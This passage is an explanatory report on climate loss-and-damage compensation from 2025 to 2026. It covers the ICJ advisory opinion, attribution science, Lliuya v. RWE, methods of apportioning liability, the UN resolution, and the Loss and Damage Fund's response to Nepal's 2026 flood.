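States do not have to follow an advisory opinion. To get a binding judgment, the flooded state would have to sue, and the Court can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented. They can consent for a single case, through a clause in a treaty, or by a general declaration made in advance. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, and China has none. The climate convention's procedure for binding settlement is optional too. The countries that would face the largest claims can therefore stay out of court.

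The reply to this objection is that the Court described obligations that already exist (100). A state that ignores the opinion may still breach the underlying law, which other courts can apply. Some of these, including national courts, do not need a foreign government to accept the International Court's jurisdiction. The opinion is also consistent with other judges' views. IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy* (2026), a supplement to a law school casebook, sets out two further advisory opinions on climate change, from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Tribunal called the due diligence standard stringent in 2024, and the International Court cited it.

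The opinion seems likely to help claimants more in negotiations than in a lawsuit over one flood. An island state can now point out to a donor that, in the unanimous view of 14 judges, the agreement on the Fund did not replace the law of state responsibility. The donor can still point out that no court has the power to make it pay.

### The judges' separate views

Eleven of the fourteen judges added a total of twelve separate opinions or declarations. A judge can vote for an opinion and still disagree with parts of its reasoning.

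Several judges thought the Court had been too cautious. Judge Yusuf objected to its treatment of question (b), in which the General Assembly had asked about consequences towards specially affected and vulnerable states. The Court answered that these states had the same remedies as all others, and Yusuf argued that this went beyond interpreting the question. Papadaki (2026) also doubts that the Court's reading follows the wording and intent of the request. The criticism has force, since the Assembly would hardly have singled out small islands if it had wanted only the general rules. In the Court's defence, the law of responsibility has no separate category for vulnerable victims, and the Court had said that its task was to state existing law.

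Judge Bhandari suggested more specific remedies, including a trust fund to manage money for the beneficiaries and symbolic awards for harm that has no financial value. Both would suit losses such as a sacred glacier or an abandoned burial ground, for which ordinary compensation works badly.

Other judges regretted the Court's treatment of the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. The Court called this right essential for the enjoyment of other human rights (393). David Boyd, a former UN special rapporteur, points out in JURIST's *Former UN Special Rapporteur David Boyd hails ‘unprecedented clarity’* that the Court did not say whether the right is part of customary law. If it were, it would bind states that have signed no treaty on the subject.

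Criticism also came from the other direction. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, Judge Tomka wrote that the Court "could have taken a more prudent approach" when it said that a state does not necessarily cease to exist if it loses one of its constituent elements, such as its territory to the sea. His disagreement was about statehood, not compensation. In his declaration, Judge Nolte discussed what such an opinion could mean for the legitimacy of courts.

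A commentary from Columbia Law School argues that the Court stated its principles in broad and abstract terms to minimise backlash, and so glossed over the most sensitive disputes. UCLouvain's *Climate Justice in The Hague* describes the interpretation as "ambitious but formalistic". This fits the part on compensation, where the judges agreed on every general rule but left the start date, the method of allocation and the proof of one state's share to whichever court hears the first claim.

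## Proving and dividing climate damage after the opinion, 2025 to 2026

To win compensation under the Court's test, the flooded state from the earlier example would have to prove a breach, link it to the flood and put a sum on its losses. Lawyers would argue over the breach, and the sum depends largely on local records. Attribution science can help establish the link by estimating how much climate change increased the flood's likelihood or severity. Researchers now also offer courts figures for how much one emitter contributed.

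### From one company's emissions to a loss in dollars

Early attribution studies estimated how much warming had changed the risk of an event. If warming tripled the chance of a flood, it is responsible for two-thirds of the risk, because only one in three such floods would have happened without it. On that method, the 40 percent in the flood example would mean that warming had made such a flood about two-thirds more likely. But a change in risk is a poor guide to cost. If warming raises a river by 20 centimetres, the extra water may do no damage, or it may top the embankment and cause nearly all the damage.

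Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, a paper in *Nature*, estimate losses directly. They start from a public database of emissions from 111 "carbon majors", the largest fossil fuel producers, and count both the production of the fuel and its burning by customers. On that basis Chevron accounts for 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon between 1920 and 2020. The method then has three steps:

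1. *Global temperature.* They run a simplified climate model with all human emissions and again with one company's emissions left out. The difference is that company's contribution. They repeat this more than 1,000 times with different assumptions about how the climate responds. Chevron comes out at about 0.025 degrees Celsius of the more than 1 degree of warming by 2020.
2. *Local heat.* Using 80 simulations from larger climate models, they convert the global figure into a change in the five hottest days of the year in each region. ExxonMobil's emissions made those days 0.036 degrees hotter on average between 1991 and 2020.
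3. *Income.* They apply a statistical relationship between hot days and economic growth. Tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree, while temperate regions see modest effects. Economies recover from a hot year within two or three years, and the calculation allows for this.

For a tropical country with a $100 billion economy, 0.036 degrees at one point per degree comes to $36 million in a single year.

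Callahan and Mankin find that, across all regions and years, the world would be $28 trillion richer without the extreme heat caused by the 111 companies, with a 90 percent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share is between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion, a more than fourfold range. According to IntelliNews' *Just 111 of the world’s biggest companies are causing $28 trillion worth*, the analysis ties each 1 percent of global emissions since 1990 to $502 billion in heat losses. A state with 5 percent of those emissions would account for about $2.5 trillion.

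Callahan and Mankin conclude that the scientific case for climate liability "is closed", but leave the courts to decide whether anyone can sue on it. They have shown that the damage can be calculated, and even their lowest estimate is a great deal of money. A defendant could still raise several objections.

The study holds the world oil trade constant. If Chevron had never drilled, other companies would probably have sold some of the same oil, so the model estimates the effect of Chevron's emissions, not how the world would look without Chevron. The study also leaves out any income gains from the fuel. It covers only heat, partly because heat's link to warming is so firm. A flood claim would need a separate model of the river and the buildings beside it.

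In a claim against a state, a modeller could easily remove only the emissions that proper regulation would have prevented, but no climate model can calculate how many tonnes those emissions amount to.

Evidence of climate damage is growing, at least for heat. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* examines 213 heatwaves and finds that climate change made all of them more likely and more intense. The 180 producers it covers account for about half of the increase in intensity since the late nineteenth century, and 14 of them contributed as much as the other 166. Courts have not yet awarded damages based on such findings. In May 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded anywhere, and that none of those had led to liability damages.

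### Lliuya v. RWE

The one case that came close to testing this kind of evidence concerned the home of Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Huaraz, in the Peruvian Andes, about 25 kilometres from a swollen glacial lake called Palcacocha. In 2015 he sued RWE, Germany's largest electricity producer, in its home city of Essen. He wanted it to pay 0.47 percent of the cost of flood defences. Climate Case Chart's *Luciano Lliuya v. RWE AG* describes that percentage as RWE's estimated share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1751. TerraDaily puts the claim at 17,000 euros, which implies that the defences would cost about 3.6 million euros.

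The Essen court dismissed the case because it saw no "linear causal chain" from the power plants to the lake. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed and called for evidence, and in 2022 its judges travelled to Huaraz to inspect the site. They ruled on 28 May 2025, eight weeks before the International Court of Justice gave its opinion.

Lliuya lost, but the Hamm court first spent more than 50 pages explaining why his claim was legally sound. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* sets out the reasoning:

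- A property owner can use section 1004 of the German Civil Code, a rule about interference with property, against a large emitter. If the emitter refuses to help prevent the damage, a court can order it to bear a share of the cost that matches its share of emissions.
- It does not matter that RWE had permits. The claimant has to show an unlawful result, here the threat to the house, and does not have to show that the company broke a duty.
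- RWE's share of industrial carbon dioxide emissions, which the court put at 0.38 percent, is big enough to count, since no single emitter exceeds 3.6 percent. An average German's share, 0.0000000628 percent, is not.
- A well-informed observer in RWE's position could have foreseen the harm from the mid-1960s.
- The distance between Germany and Peru is no defence, and Lliuya did not have to sue the largest emitter first.

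The second point brings the ruling close to strict liability. The case also avoided the problem of consent, because a German company cannot refuse to appear before a German court.

The claim failed because the court found no serious flood threat to Lliuya's house. The court's own experts put the chance that a flood wave would reach it within 30 years at about 1 percent. According to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), the court expected the water to be only a few centimetres deep and too slow to endanger the structure. Lliuya's expert objected that warming permafrost weakens the rock above the lake, and the law firm Baker McKenzie reports that he put the risk at 10 or even 20 percent. The judges rejected this general "climate factor" and relied on the site analysis. Because they found no serious threat, they never examined whether RWE's emissions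 had caused one.

Both sides claimed to have won. RWE announced in *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) that the attempt to create a precedent had failed. Germanwatch, which supported Lliuya, said in *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) that the court "made legal history". RWE has a point, because the principles did not decide the case and a later court could depart from them. But a claimant with a house in greater danger now has a detailed judgment to cite, and Lexxion notes that the case has already inspired others, including one against the cement maker Holcim.

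The ruling concerned the cost of preventing damage, so it does not settle how a court would treat a house that a flood had already destroyed. It suggests that local evidence may be harder to obtain than evidence about the global climate. Lliuya could not prove the risk to one building, despite having ten years, the backing of an NGO and a visit from the judges.

### Who pays how much of $1 billion

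The Hamm court divided costs by share of all industrial emissions. The International Court of Justice left others to work out how to divide them between states, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (2026) calls the hardest part. Several methods exist, and a state's bill can be several times larger under one than under another.

In the invented flood, climate change caused $400 million of the $1 billion in damage. If every emitter pays for everything it has emitted since industrialisation, RWE owes 0.38 percent of the $400 million, or $1.52 million. No single emitter of the kind the Hamm court had in mind owes more than $14.4 million. The average German owes 25 cents. If that average covers all of the country's emissions, some 83 million Germans together owe about $21 million.

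If emitters are liable only for emissions since 1990, when governments were about to negotiate the climate convention and could hardly plead ignorance, the flooded state can claim at most $168 million of the $400 million from all emitters combined. The other $232 million is excluded because, on the IPCC estimate that the Court cited, 58 percent of all emissions up to 2019 came before 1990.

A 1990 start can also work in another way, with the whole $400 million divided according to emissions since 1990. To see the difference, suppose that the world emitted 100 units up to 2019, 58 of them before 1990, and that two invented states emitted 10 units each:

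| | Early industrialiser | Late industrialiser |
|---|---|---|
| Units before 1990 | 8 | 2 |
| Units since 1990 | 2 | 8 |
| Bill if all emissions count | $40 million | $40 million |
| Bill if older emissions are excused | $8 million | $32 million |
| Bill if recent emitters cover the whole loss | $19 million | $76 million |

In the last row, the flooded state is fully compensated, but the late industrialiser pays for warming that others caused. The row above it fits the law of state responsibility better, since a state owes compensation only for its own breach, but the victim then bears more than half of the climate damage.

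The Court left the starting date open. Its silence on historic emissions weakens the opinion for the global South, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. The Hamm court's date in the mid-1960s would add 25 years of emissions, but it comes from German property law and is not binding in disputes between states. The Court was firmer on old commitments. According to EJIL: Talk!, it treated failure to meet one, such as an expired Kyoto Protocol target, as a possible wrongful act.

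Counting emissions per person changes the result again. Suppose two states each produced 5 percent of emissions, but one has 1 percent of the world's population and the other has 5 percent. If each may emit in proportion to its population and pays only for the excess, the first owes $16 million for the flood and the second owes nothing. Under a simple division by emissions, each would owe $20 million. The per-person method favors populous developing countries, but it is hard to derive from the law of responsibility, in which the injured state's claim concerns the harm done, not any state's fair share of emissions.

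The figures also depend on where one counts a tonne of carbon dioxide. Most inventories assign it to the country where it is emitted. If a steel mill moves from Europe to Asia and ships its steel back, the emissions move with it, although the same people use the steel. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Climate Protection and the Global North South Divide* reports that Judge Xue raised this transfer of carbon-intensive production to developing countries in her separate opinion. Counting by consumption would assign the emissions to the buyers instead, and the carbon majors studies assign them to whoever extracted the fuel. Each method is reasonable, but a claimant that used one against an oil exporter and another against an importer would charge twice for the same tonne.

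For a claim about due diligence, counting emissions in the country where they are released seems the most natural method, because a government can regulate plants on its own territory and has much less control over foreign ones. But the Court did not exclude fossil fuel production from states' duties, so an exporting state could not rely on this method to avoid those duties.

The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) finds that the Court gave more practical weight to what a state can do now than to what it emitted in the past. A state's wealth therefore affects whether it has broken its duty, since judges expect more of a rich state, but wealth alone does not determine what percentage of a flood's damage the state should pay for.

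Some lawyers would rather not divide liability among states. Columbia Law School's *Shared blame, shared bill?* (2025) proposes joint and several liability, the rule that the space convention applies to joint launches. The flooded state could then seek full compensation from any one solvent defendant, even a state that caused perhaps 5 percent of the damage. Governments that refused for years to accept a voluntary fund are unlikely to agree to that.

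### The damage register and the resolution of May 2026

In February 2026 Vanuatu tried to address the shortage of evidence politically, by circulating a draft General Assembly resolution to put the Court's opinion into practice. PINA, a Pacific news agency, lists 13 countries in the drafting group, including Barbados, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore. The draft would have created an International Register of Damage to collect evidence of "damage, loss or injury attributable to climate change". According to ICLRC's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263*, early drafts also raised the possibility of a new mechanism for settling reparation claims.

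The register would have let a government document a flood while the evidence was fresh, in a form that a later court or claims body could use. It would not have paid compensation or assigned blame, but Bryce Rudyk, legal adviser to the Alliance of Small Island States, told AFP that its opponents saw it as a "step along the road to reparation".

The objections came from both rich and developing countries. According to AFP's *Vanuatu pursues climate justice at UN despite backlash* (2026), the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and several oil producers argued that the register went beyond the Court's opinion. The United States also tried to stop the resolution altogether. In a cable to all American embassies, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Draft UN resolution seeks to turn International Court of Justice decision*, the State Department said the text "could pose a major threat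 to US industry" and urged Vanuatu to withdraw it immediately. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Vanuatu's lead counsel before the Court, told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that a group of countries was arguing "very aggressively" for withdrawal or a much weaker text, and was lobbying others to join.

Vanuatu kept the resolution but gave up the register in stages. A second draft asked only for a report on the idea, and by April Vanuatu had dropped that request too. "Perhaps it was too soon," Lee-Anne Sackett, Vanuatu's climate justice envoy, told AFP.

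The General Assembly adopted the remaining text on 20 May 2026, by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. China voted in favour after the register was removed. The United Nations roll call lists Pakistan as abstaining, although its floods had done much to bring about the Fund. It also lists abstentions by India, South Africa and Türkiye, the host of the next climate conference.

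Part of the explanation is money. Algeria had proposed an amendment on climate finance, which the text hardly mentioned, and Pakistan and India made similar arguments. The small island states opposed it because they did not want to renegotiate the Paris Agreement in the General Assembly. Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, who campaigned for the resolution, report that this amendment and another on energy were put to a single vote and failed by 91 to 53. Saudi Arabia wanted states to take the Court's views into account only "as appropriate", but lost the vote by 97 to 34.

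The published UN resolution is cautiously worded on reparation. The General Assembly calls on states to comply with their obligations, "noting the Court's finding" that a breach may require full reparation to injured states. It repeats the condition that the claimant must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the resolution as urging violators to provide full reparation, which is stronger than the wording. The resolution does not name any state that owes reparation or help claimants prove the causal link.

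The islands did gain something from the vote. In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly acknowledges the Court's finding that the climate treaties do not generally exclude other international law. Australia, Canada, China, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all voted for the resolution, and any of them would now find it awkward to argue the opposite in court. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* reports that the American delegate told the Assembly the resolution wrongly treated a non-binding opinion as authoritative.

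The follow-up is a report by the Secretary-General on "ways to advance compliance", due in the session that opens in September 2027, and an agenda item a year later. The Secretary-General must write the report within existing resources, without prejudice to states' legal positions and "without implying any determination of responsibility". This mandate makes it doubtful that the report will assess compliance, although Vishal Prasad, who directs the Pacific students' organisation, told the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* that it would. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) concludes that the Secretary-General cannot say who is responsible or who should pay. He could still discuss gaps in how countries record their losses, which would give Vanuatu a way to raise the register again.

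### Claims between states

No state appears to have sued another for compensation for climate damage by early December 2026. The Independent pointed out after the opinion that such litigation would be complex and expensive. The source state's breach accounts for only $5 million of the damage from the invented flood, and a claimant could spend much of that on lawyers and experts before it received anything. A case over many years of losses would make more financial sense than one over a single flood, but it would need far more evidence.

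Claimants have gone to national courts instead. Ralph Regenvanu, Vanuatu's climate minister, expects the Court's opinion to have its greatest effect in domestic courts, where citizens can force their own governments to change policy. Drilled reports that Greenpeace won a case against the Netherlands in early 2026 over its treatment of residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, partly by citing the opinion. South Korean farmers have also cited it in a claim for damages against the state-owned utility KEPCO. In both cases, though, the claimants and the defendant belong to the same state, whereas a Pacific islander seeking damages from a foreign polluter would have to sue abroad, as Lliuya did.

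## What the fund has raised and paid, 2024 to 2026

No court claim has succeeded, so countries hit by climate disasters have had to turn to the Fund. By late November 2026, three years after the Dubai decision, it had not paid any of them. It held nearly half a billion dollars and had received 176 requests from governments. The Board had set money aside for one country, Nepal, but had not yet given final approval.

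### Pledges, agreements and receipts

A government first announces a pledge, which creates no debt. It then signs a contribution agreement and finally pays, often in instalments, into a trust fund that the World Bank manages. *From Plans to Action* (Mwale, Gaulin and White, 2026) gives the totals as of 13 May 2026. Each row of the table includes the amounts in the rows below it.

| Stage | Amount | Share of pledges |
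|---|---|---|
| Pledged by 27 contributors | $822 million | 100% |
| Under signed agreement | $592 million | 72% |
| Paid | $456 million | 55% |

In September, ThePrint's *Nepal's climate compensation call tests UN Loss and Damage Fund* (2026) put the paid share at about one-third, but it was already more than half in the May figures.

The World Bank counted $474 million in available resources on 7 July, according to *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026). Donors had signed for another $128 million but not yet paid it, and had pledged $197 million without signing anything. The Bank expected to receive about $48 million in 2026, $55 million in 2027 and $26 million in 2028. These sums total about $129 million, almost exactly the signed amount, so the forecast seems to include nothing from the unsigned pledges.

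About $27 million of the $474 million consists of promissory notes, which are written promises by governments to pay cash on request. Richard Sherman, who co-chaired the design committee in 2023 and now sits on the Board for South Africa, warned against "spending what we actually don't have". The French member and the World Bank replied that promissory notes are as good as cash. But Sherman had some reason to worry, because the United Kingdom, which mostly pays with such notes, had halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund earlier in the year.

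New pledges have come slowly. Governments pledged $661 million in Dubai. By November 2025 the total had reached $789 million, according to *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage* (2025), a paper from CVF-V20, a group of climate-vulnerable countries. The total was $822 million in 2026. Climate Funds Update (2026) calls the Fund's financial future "tenuous at best". The first formal funding round will start in 2027 at the earliest.

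The United States gave up its seat on the Board in March 2025, after President Trump returned to office. The $17.5 million it had pledged in Dubai is about 2 percent of all pledges so far, so whether it is paid makes little difference to the Fund's finances. Losing the largest historical emitter as a future donor matters more. The United States broke no rule by leaving, and the no-liability line it insisted on in 2023 still protects the other donors.

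### How the pledges compare with yearly losses

Estimates of yearly loss differ partly because they count different things. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a campaign's press release, cites research estimating that economic loss and damage in developing countries will average around $400 billion a year by 2030. That figure excludes deaths and the loss of culture. Governments' total pledges since 2023 equal 0.2 percent of that yearly amount.

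In 2023, developing countries cited an estimate of $150 billion to $300 billion a year, which counts only the cost of coping with disasters and rebuilding. The pledges would cover 0.3 to 0.5 percent of one year's cost.

Nobody has proposed that the Fund pay for all of this. Its rules direct it to "priority gaps", and insurance, relief agencies and national budgets pay for part of the rest. But even 1 percent of the lowest estimate would be $1.5 billion a year, nearly twice the total pledged in three years.

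The fund's 27 contributors have pledged an average of $30 million each. Richer governments had feared unbounded commitments, according to Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year and what comes next*, but these have not followed.

### The start-up phase

The Board negotiated the rules for a trial period in Barbados in April 2025 and named them the Barbados Implementation Modalities. They provide $250 million for 2025 and 2026, all of it in grants. FRLD's *Overview of the Barbados Implementation Modalities* (2026), a set of slides from the Fund itself, sets out the procedure, which has eleven steps. In shortened form:

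1. The Board opens a call for requests. The first ran from 15 December 2025 to 15 June 2026.
2. A government asks for a grant of between $5 million and $20 million. It can be for economic or non-economic losses.
3. The Fund's secretariat checks that the request is complete and reviews it. The criteria are whether the country itself leads the work, what results it expects, and how the project fits with others in the country.
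4. The government responds to the reviewers' comments.
5. The secretariat presents the request to the Board, which decides.
6. The parties sign a legal agreement, and the project can start.

The money can reach a country by several routes. One is through a partner organisation that another climate fund has already vetted, such as a national agency or a development bank. Another is direct budget support, which sends the grant through the government's own financial system. Many developing countries wanted budget support because it lets their own institutions decide how to spend the money. The Board adopted the rules for it only in April 2026, less than two months before the call closed.

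At least half of the $250 million must go to small island states and the least developed countries. Germany, France, the United Kingdom, the European Union and other donors had asked for this minimum, according to Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*. The Loss and Damage Collaboration, a network of researchers and campaigners, called it a tactic to limit which developing countries could receive support. The minimum puts middle-income countries such as Pakistan at a disadvantage, but it also protects governments with few staff from losing out to those that can write better proposals when every country applies at once.

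By the April meeting only ten countries had applied, and the secretariat could assess only five of the proposals. Most applicants filed close to the deadline. By 29 June the secretariat had received 176 requests totalling $2.8 billion, and Eco-Business' *Loss and damage fund faces US$2.8bn gap as first projects move ahead* put the demand at up to $3 billion. The cap of $20 million per request holds this figure down, since 176 requests could not have totalled more than about $3.5 billion, however large the losses were.

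### Why the Board approved nothing in July

The Board was due to approve the first grants at its meeting in Manila in July 2026. According to *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, the secretariat had finished processing four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, worth a total of $77.4 million, but the Board did not consider them. It asked instead for a larger "starter package" at its next meeting, so that countries whose papers were still under review would have a fair chance.

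The Board also added $92 million for grants, bringing the total to $342 million, or 12 percent of what governments had asked for. That is enough for about 21 grants at the average request of $15.9 million, and the other 155 applicants would have to wait or give up. Adao Soares Barbosa of Timor-Leste hoped each of the least developed countries would get at least one grant. One grant of average size for each of these roughly 45 countries would cost about $715 million, more than twice the money available. Ruleta Camacho-Thomas of Antigua and Barbuda said of the negotiation, "we're trading off on people's lives", and called the Fund "woefully undercapitalized".

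Members from developed countries wanted to delay the approvals until the March 2027 meeting. Developing countries resisted, and the Board settled on 15 to 18 December 2026. Harjeet Singh, who leads the Fill the Fund campaign, told ThePrint that developed countries deliberately slow payments because an empty fund would put them under pressure to refill it. The attempted delay fits this explanation. But a small secretariat had received most of the 176 requests within about two months, so some delay was likely whatever the donors wanted.

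Developed countries wanted the Board to start "encouraging" new contributions, while Saudi Arabia, backed by other developing countries, insisted on "urging", the verb from the Dubai decision. Developing countries won the wording they wanted, along with a request for options to speed up the next funding round, but developed countries blocked a pledging event in 2026. The Board's co-chairs had warned in a paper that the Fund might run out of capital by the end of 2027.

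A dispute with the World Bank could hold up payments even after the Board approves them. The trustee agreement requires organisations that receive money to meet standards equivalent to those of the development banks, and the process for checking this must be "satisfactory to the Trustee", which is the Bank. Hong reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Bank thinks the Board's process is not explicit enough. Governments had such conflicts in mind in Dubai when they made it a condition of the Bank hosting the Fund that the Fund's rules prevail over the Bank's. The dispute has already stalled a $7.5 million programme to help countries prepare their applications, because members could not agree on who should sign the contracts.

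### The flood in Nepal and the demand for compensation

On 26 August 2026 a mass of rock and ice broke loose in the Himalayas near Nepal's border with China and sent flash floods down the Bhote Koshi and Trishuli valleys. *Not the best climate for climate finance* (Awale) reports that by late October searchers had recovered the remains of about 1,500 people, and at least 5,000 were still missing. The floods directly affected more than 60,000 people and damaged or destroyed twelve hydropower plants, some still under construction.

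Five days after the flood, Nepal's finance and environment ministers wrote to the Fund for urgent help. The government asked for "justice and compensation" and spoke of a "legal and moral liability". Shishir Khanal, the foreign minister, told local media that large emitters such as China, the United States and India had a historical responsibility to compensate countries like Nepal, which produces about 0.1 percent of global emissions.

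After a backlash in the media, Khanal said on 4 September that nobody in the government had asked India, China, the United States or any other country for compensation. India replied the same day that developed countries were historically responsible and should take the lead. Nepal's two neighbours, India and China, are large emitters, and India also regularly gives it aid, so Nepal had much to lose by saying which countries owed it compensation.

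A country applying to the Fund does not name anyone as owing it money. Arabinda Misra of TERI University in India told ThePrint that the Fund is "explicitly not a compensation mechanism". Nepal could call the money compensation in speeches, but it had to apply for a grant. It asked for $20 million, the most the rules allow for one project. Raju Pandit Chhetri, a Nepali climate negotiator, said this was for rapid response and would be "a peanut" if spent on reconstruction, according to Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026).

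### The emergency meeting of 22 October

The Fund's rules allow it to pay immediately after a disaster, but it had no procedure for emergencies. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that the eleven-step cycle was the Fund's only process, and that Nepal appealed after the call had closed. Eight Board members from Africa, Asia and the least developed countries asked for an extraordinary meeting. Members for the small island states and for Latin America and the Caribbean wrote in support, although their countries were competing for the same money.

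The Board met online on 22 October, 52 days after Nepal's letter. It provisionally set aside $21.6 million ($20 million for Nepal and $1.6 million in oversight fees) and agreed to let Nepal apply outside the normal period as a pilot. Nepal must still submit a detailed proposal, and the Board must approve it before the Bank transfers any money. CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) called this the Fund's first funding decision.

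Nepal's government estimated the damage and economic losses at $2.69 billion and the cost of recovery and reconstruction at $4.71 billion. The $20 million grant is 0.7 percent of the damage and losses and 0.42 percent of the recovery cost, or 0.46 percent with fees, which Nepal will not receive. Carbon Brief also compares the grant with the sum of the two estimates, which gives 0.3 percent, but this probably counts some things twice, since a ruined bridge is both a loss and something to rebuild. The grant comes to about $330 for each person directly affected. All the money the Fund held in July would have covered a tenth of the recovery cost. The Kathmandu Post's *After Nepal's recent disaster, it wants to test whether COP31 can deliver* (2026) reported that the country was taking on more loans to rebuild.

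Some members reportedly had reservations about the decision and said it should not set a precedent for other claims. Singh attributed this position to the developed countries, which he said also did not want to prejudge the Fund's long-term design. Their worry is understandable, because the Board had about $96 million left for new decisions after the July allocations, and Nepal's money reduced that to about $75 million. Three or four more emergencies on the same terms would use it up. Manjeet Dhakal, an adviser to the group of least developed countries, welcomed the decision for its "long-term relevance in terms of setting a precedent". The next applicant will cite it despite some members' reservations.

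### What caused the flood

Critics of Nepal's claim argued that geological forces had set off the avalanche, and that so many people died because of recent building along a dangerous river. Manjeet Dhakal replied that World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists who study extreme events soon after they happen, had strongly linked the floods to global warming. Misra was more careful, saying in early September that the disaster fitted a well-documented pattern of warming but that it was too early to call climate change its confirmed cause.

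These positions are compatible. Warming can loosen a slope that earthquakes have already weakened, and houses near the river add to the toll in either case. A court would have to separate these causes before awarding compensation. The Fund's governing instrument requires no proof of attribution, so the Board was able to set the money aside while the causes were still in dispute.

Good records would still help Nepal write a stronger proposal for the Fund, and the government would need the same records if it ever went to court. Chhetri (2026) argues in *Nepal needs its own evidence for post-flood climate justice* that the country needs more research and data of its own to make robust claims.

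### Whether the Board had already approved other requests

Some reports gave the impression that Nepal was already due to receive money. Before the October meeting, Giri wrote in *Nepal secures $20 million from Loss and Damage Fund* that the Fund had approved $20 million based on a proposal from earlier in the year. The source was Maheshwar Dhakal, a Nepali official and alternate Board member, who spoke of having received "confirmation" of the money.

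The Board's decisions contradict this. In July it approved no requests, and it moved its next regular meeting from October to December. Giri also reports that a Nepali agency still had to address the reviewers' comments. Under the Fund's procedure, a government does that before the secretariat presents the request to the Board. Nepal's earlier proposal had therefore reached the review stage, and the official seems to have mistaken a favourable review for approval.

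The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal's historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026) reported on 27 October that the Fund had not yet paid any country. The Italian outlet Il Post's *Il fondo per i danni climatici non ha ancora ripagato nessuno* (2026) reported on 11 November that Nepal's money had not arrived. At the climate talks later that month, New Zealand still described the first approvals as upcoming. As of early December 2026, the decision on the starter package was still to be made at the Manila meeting, which begins on 15 December.

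### The Antalya talks

The yearly climate conference ran in Antalya from 9 to 22 November 2026 and overran by more than any before it. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the main political text, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) lists support for countries struck by disasters among the "fairly limited or procedural" results.

The parties had to decide what guidance to give the Board on loss and damage. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, reports that the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand wanted to give none. Developing countries wanted a faster way to pay after disasters and stronger wording on who should contribute.

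The first draft asked the Board to prioritize procedures for rapid payment and to consider "indicators and triggers" that would start payment after an extreme event. As with parametric insurance, the fund would then pay without a special meeting. China wanted a deadline for the new procedures so that the next disaster would not require another extraordinary session. The European Union objected that this amounted to "micro-managing" the Board, and the co-chairs of the talks removed the passage because the parties disagreed too much.

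In the adopted text, the parties welcome the October meeting and encourage the Board to draw lessons from its response when it designs the long-term Fund. The Board may still create a fast procedure, but it has no instruction or deadline to do so. The European Union reasonably argues that a conference of nearly 200 governments is badly placed to design payment triggers. The conference could have avoided that problem by asking the Board to design them by a certain date.

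The wording on contributions became weaker with each draft:

| Draft | What the parties would have said about money |
|---|---|
| Early option, which the least developed countries preferred | A call on developed countries for new, substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions |
| Draft of 17 November | Recognition that adequate and predictable resources matter, and encouragement to scale them up; no mention of who should pay |
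| Adopted text, 22 November | No reference to the importance of adequate and predictable resources |

The Arab Group had also asked for a reference to the paragraph of the Dubai decision that urges developed countries to provide support. The European Union and Canada said this did not fit the effort to shorten the text. The Arab Group was "puzzled", since every government present had agreed to that paragraph in 2023. The Board had also cited it in July. Developing countries accepted the final version late in the extra time, when several other texts were arriving at once. They lost no existing commitment, because the Dubai paragraph still stands. But two weeks of talks, with Nepal's flood on delegates' minds, had produced no new request for money.

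### Small payments without proof of fault

The Fund's main advantage is that a country does not have to prove wrongdoing. Nepal got a provisional decision in less than two months, while Lliuya spent ten years in the German courts seeking a much smaller sum and received nothing.

The amount also looks less absurd beside what one lawsuit might bring. If Nepal sued a source state whose breach accounted for 0.5 percent of the damage, as in the invented flood, the court would award about $13 million of the $2.69 billion total. The Fund's $20 million is more than that, and Nepal can ask for it without finding a court with authority over the defendant.

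However, the Fund caps its grants, so they don't keep growing with the damage as a claim for compensation would. A country with a $200 million flood can ask for a tenth of its losses, but Nepal could ask for less than a hundredth. If every emitter had to pay for its part in the Nepal flood under strict liability, and climate change had caused 40 percent of the damage, as in the same example, emitters would owe about $1.08 billion in total, more than fifty times the cap. Applicants must also still prove their case in a proposal, satisfy reviewers and perhaps the World Bank, and compete with 175 other requests.

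The Fund is short of money and makes small payments because its donors decide for themselves how much to give, not because it pays without proof of fault. The nuclear conventions that AOSIS copied in 1991 also compensate victims without proof of fault, but their member states have agreed in advance to pay. Nepal would have received no more from the Fund's donors if it had proved exactly what caused the flood.

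## Is payment without liability fair to those harmed?

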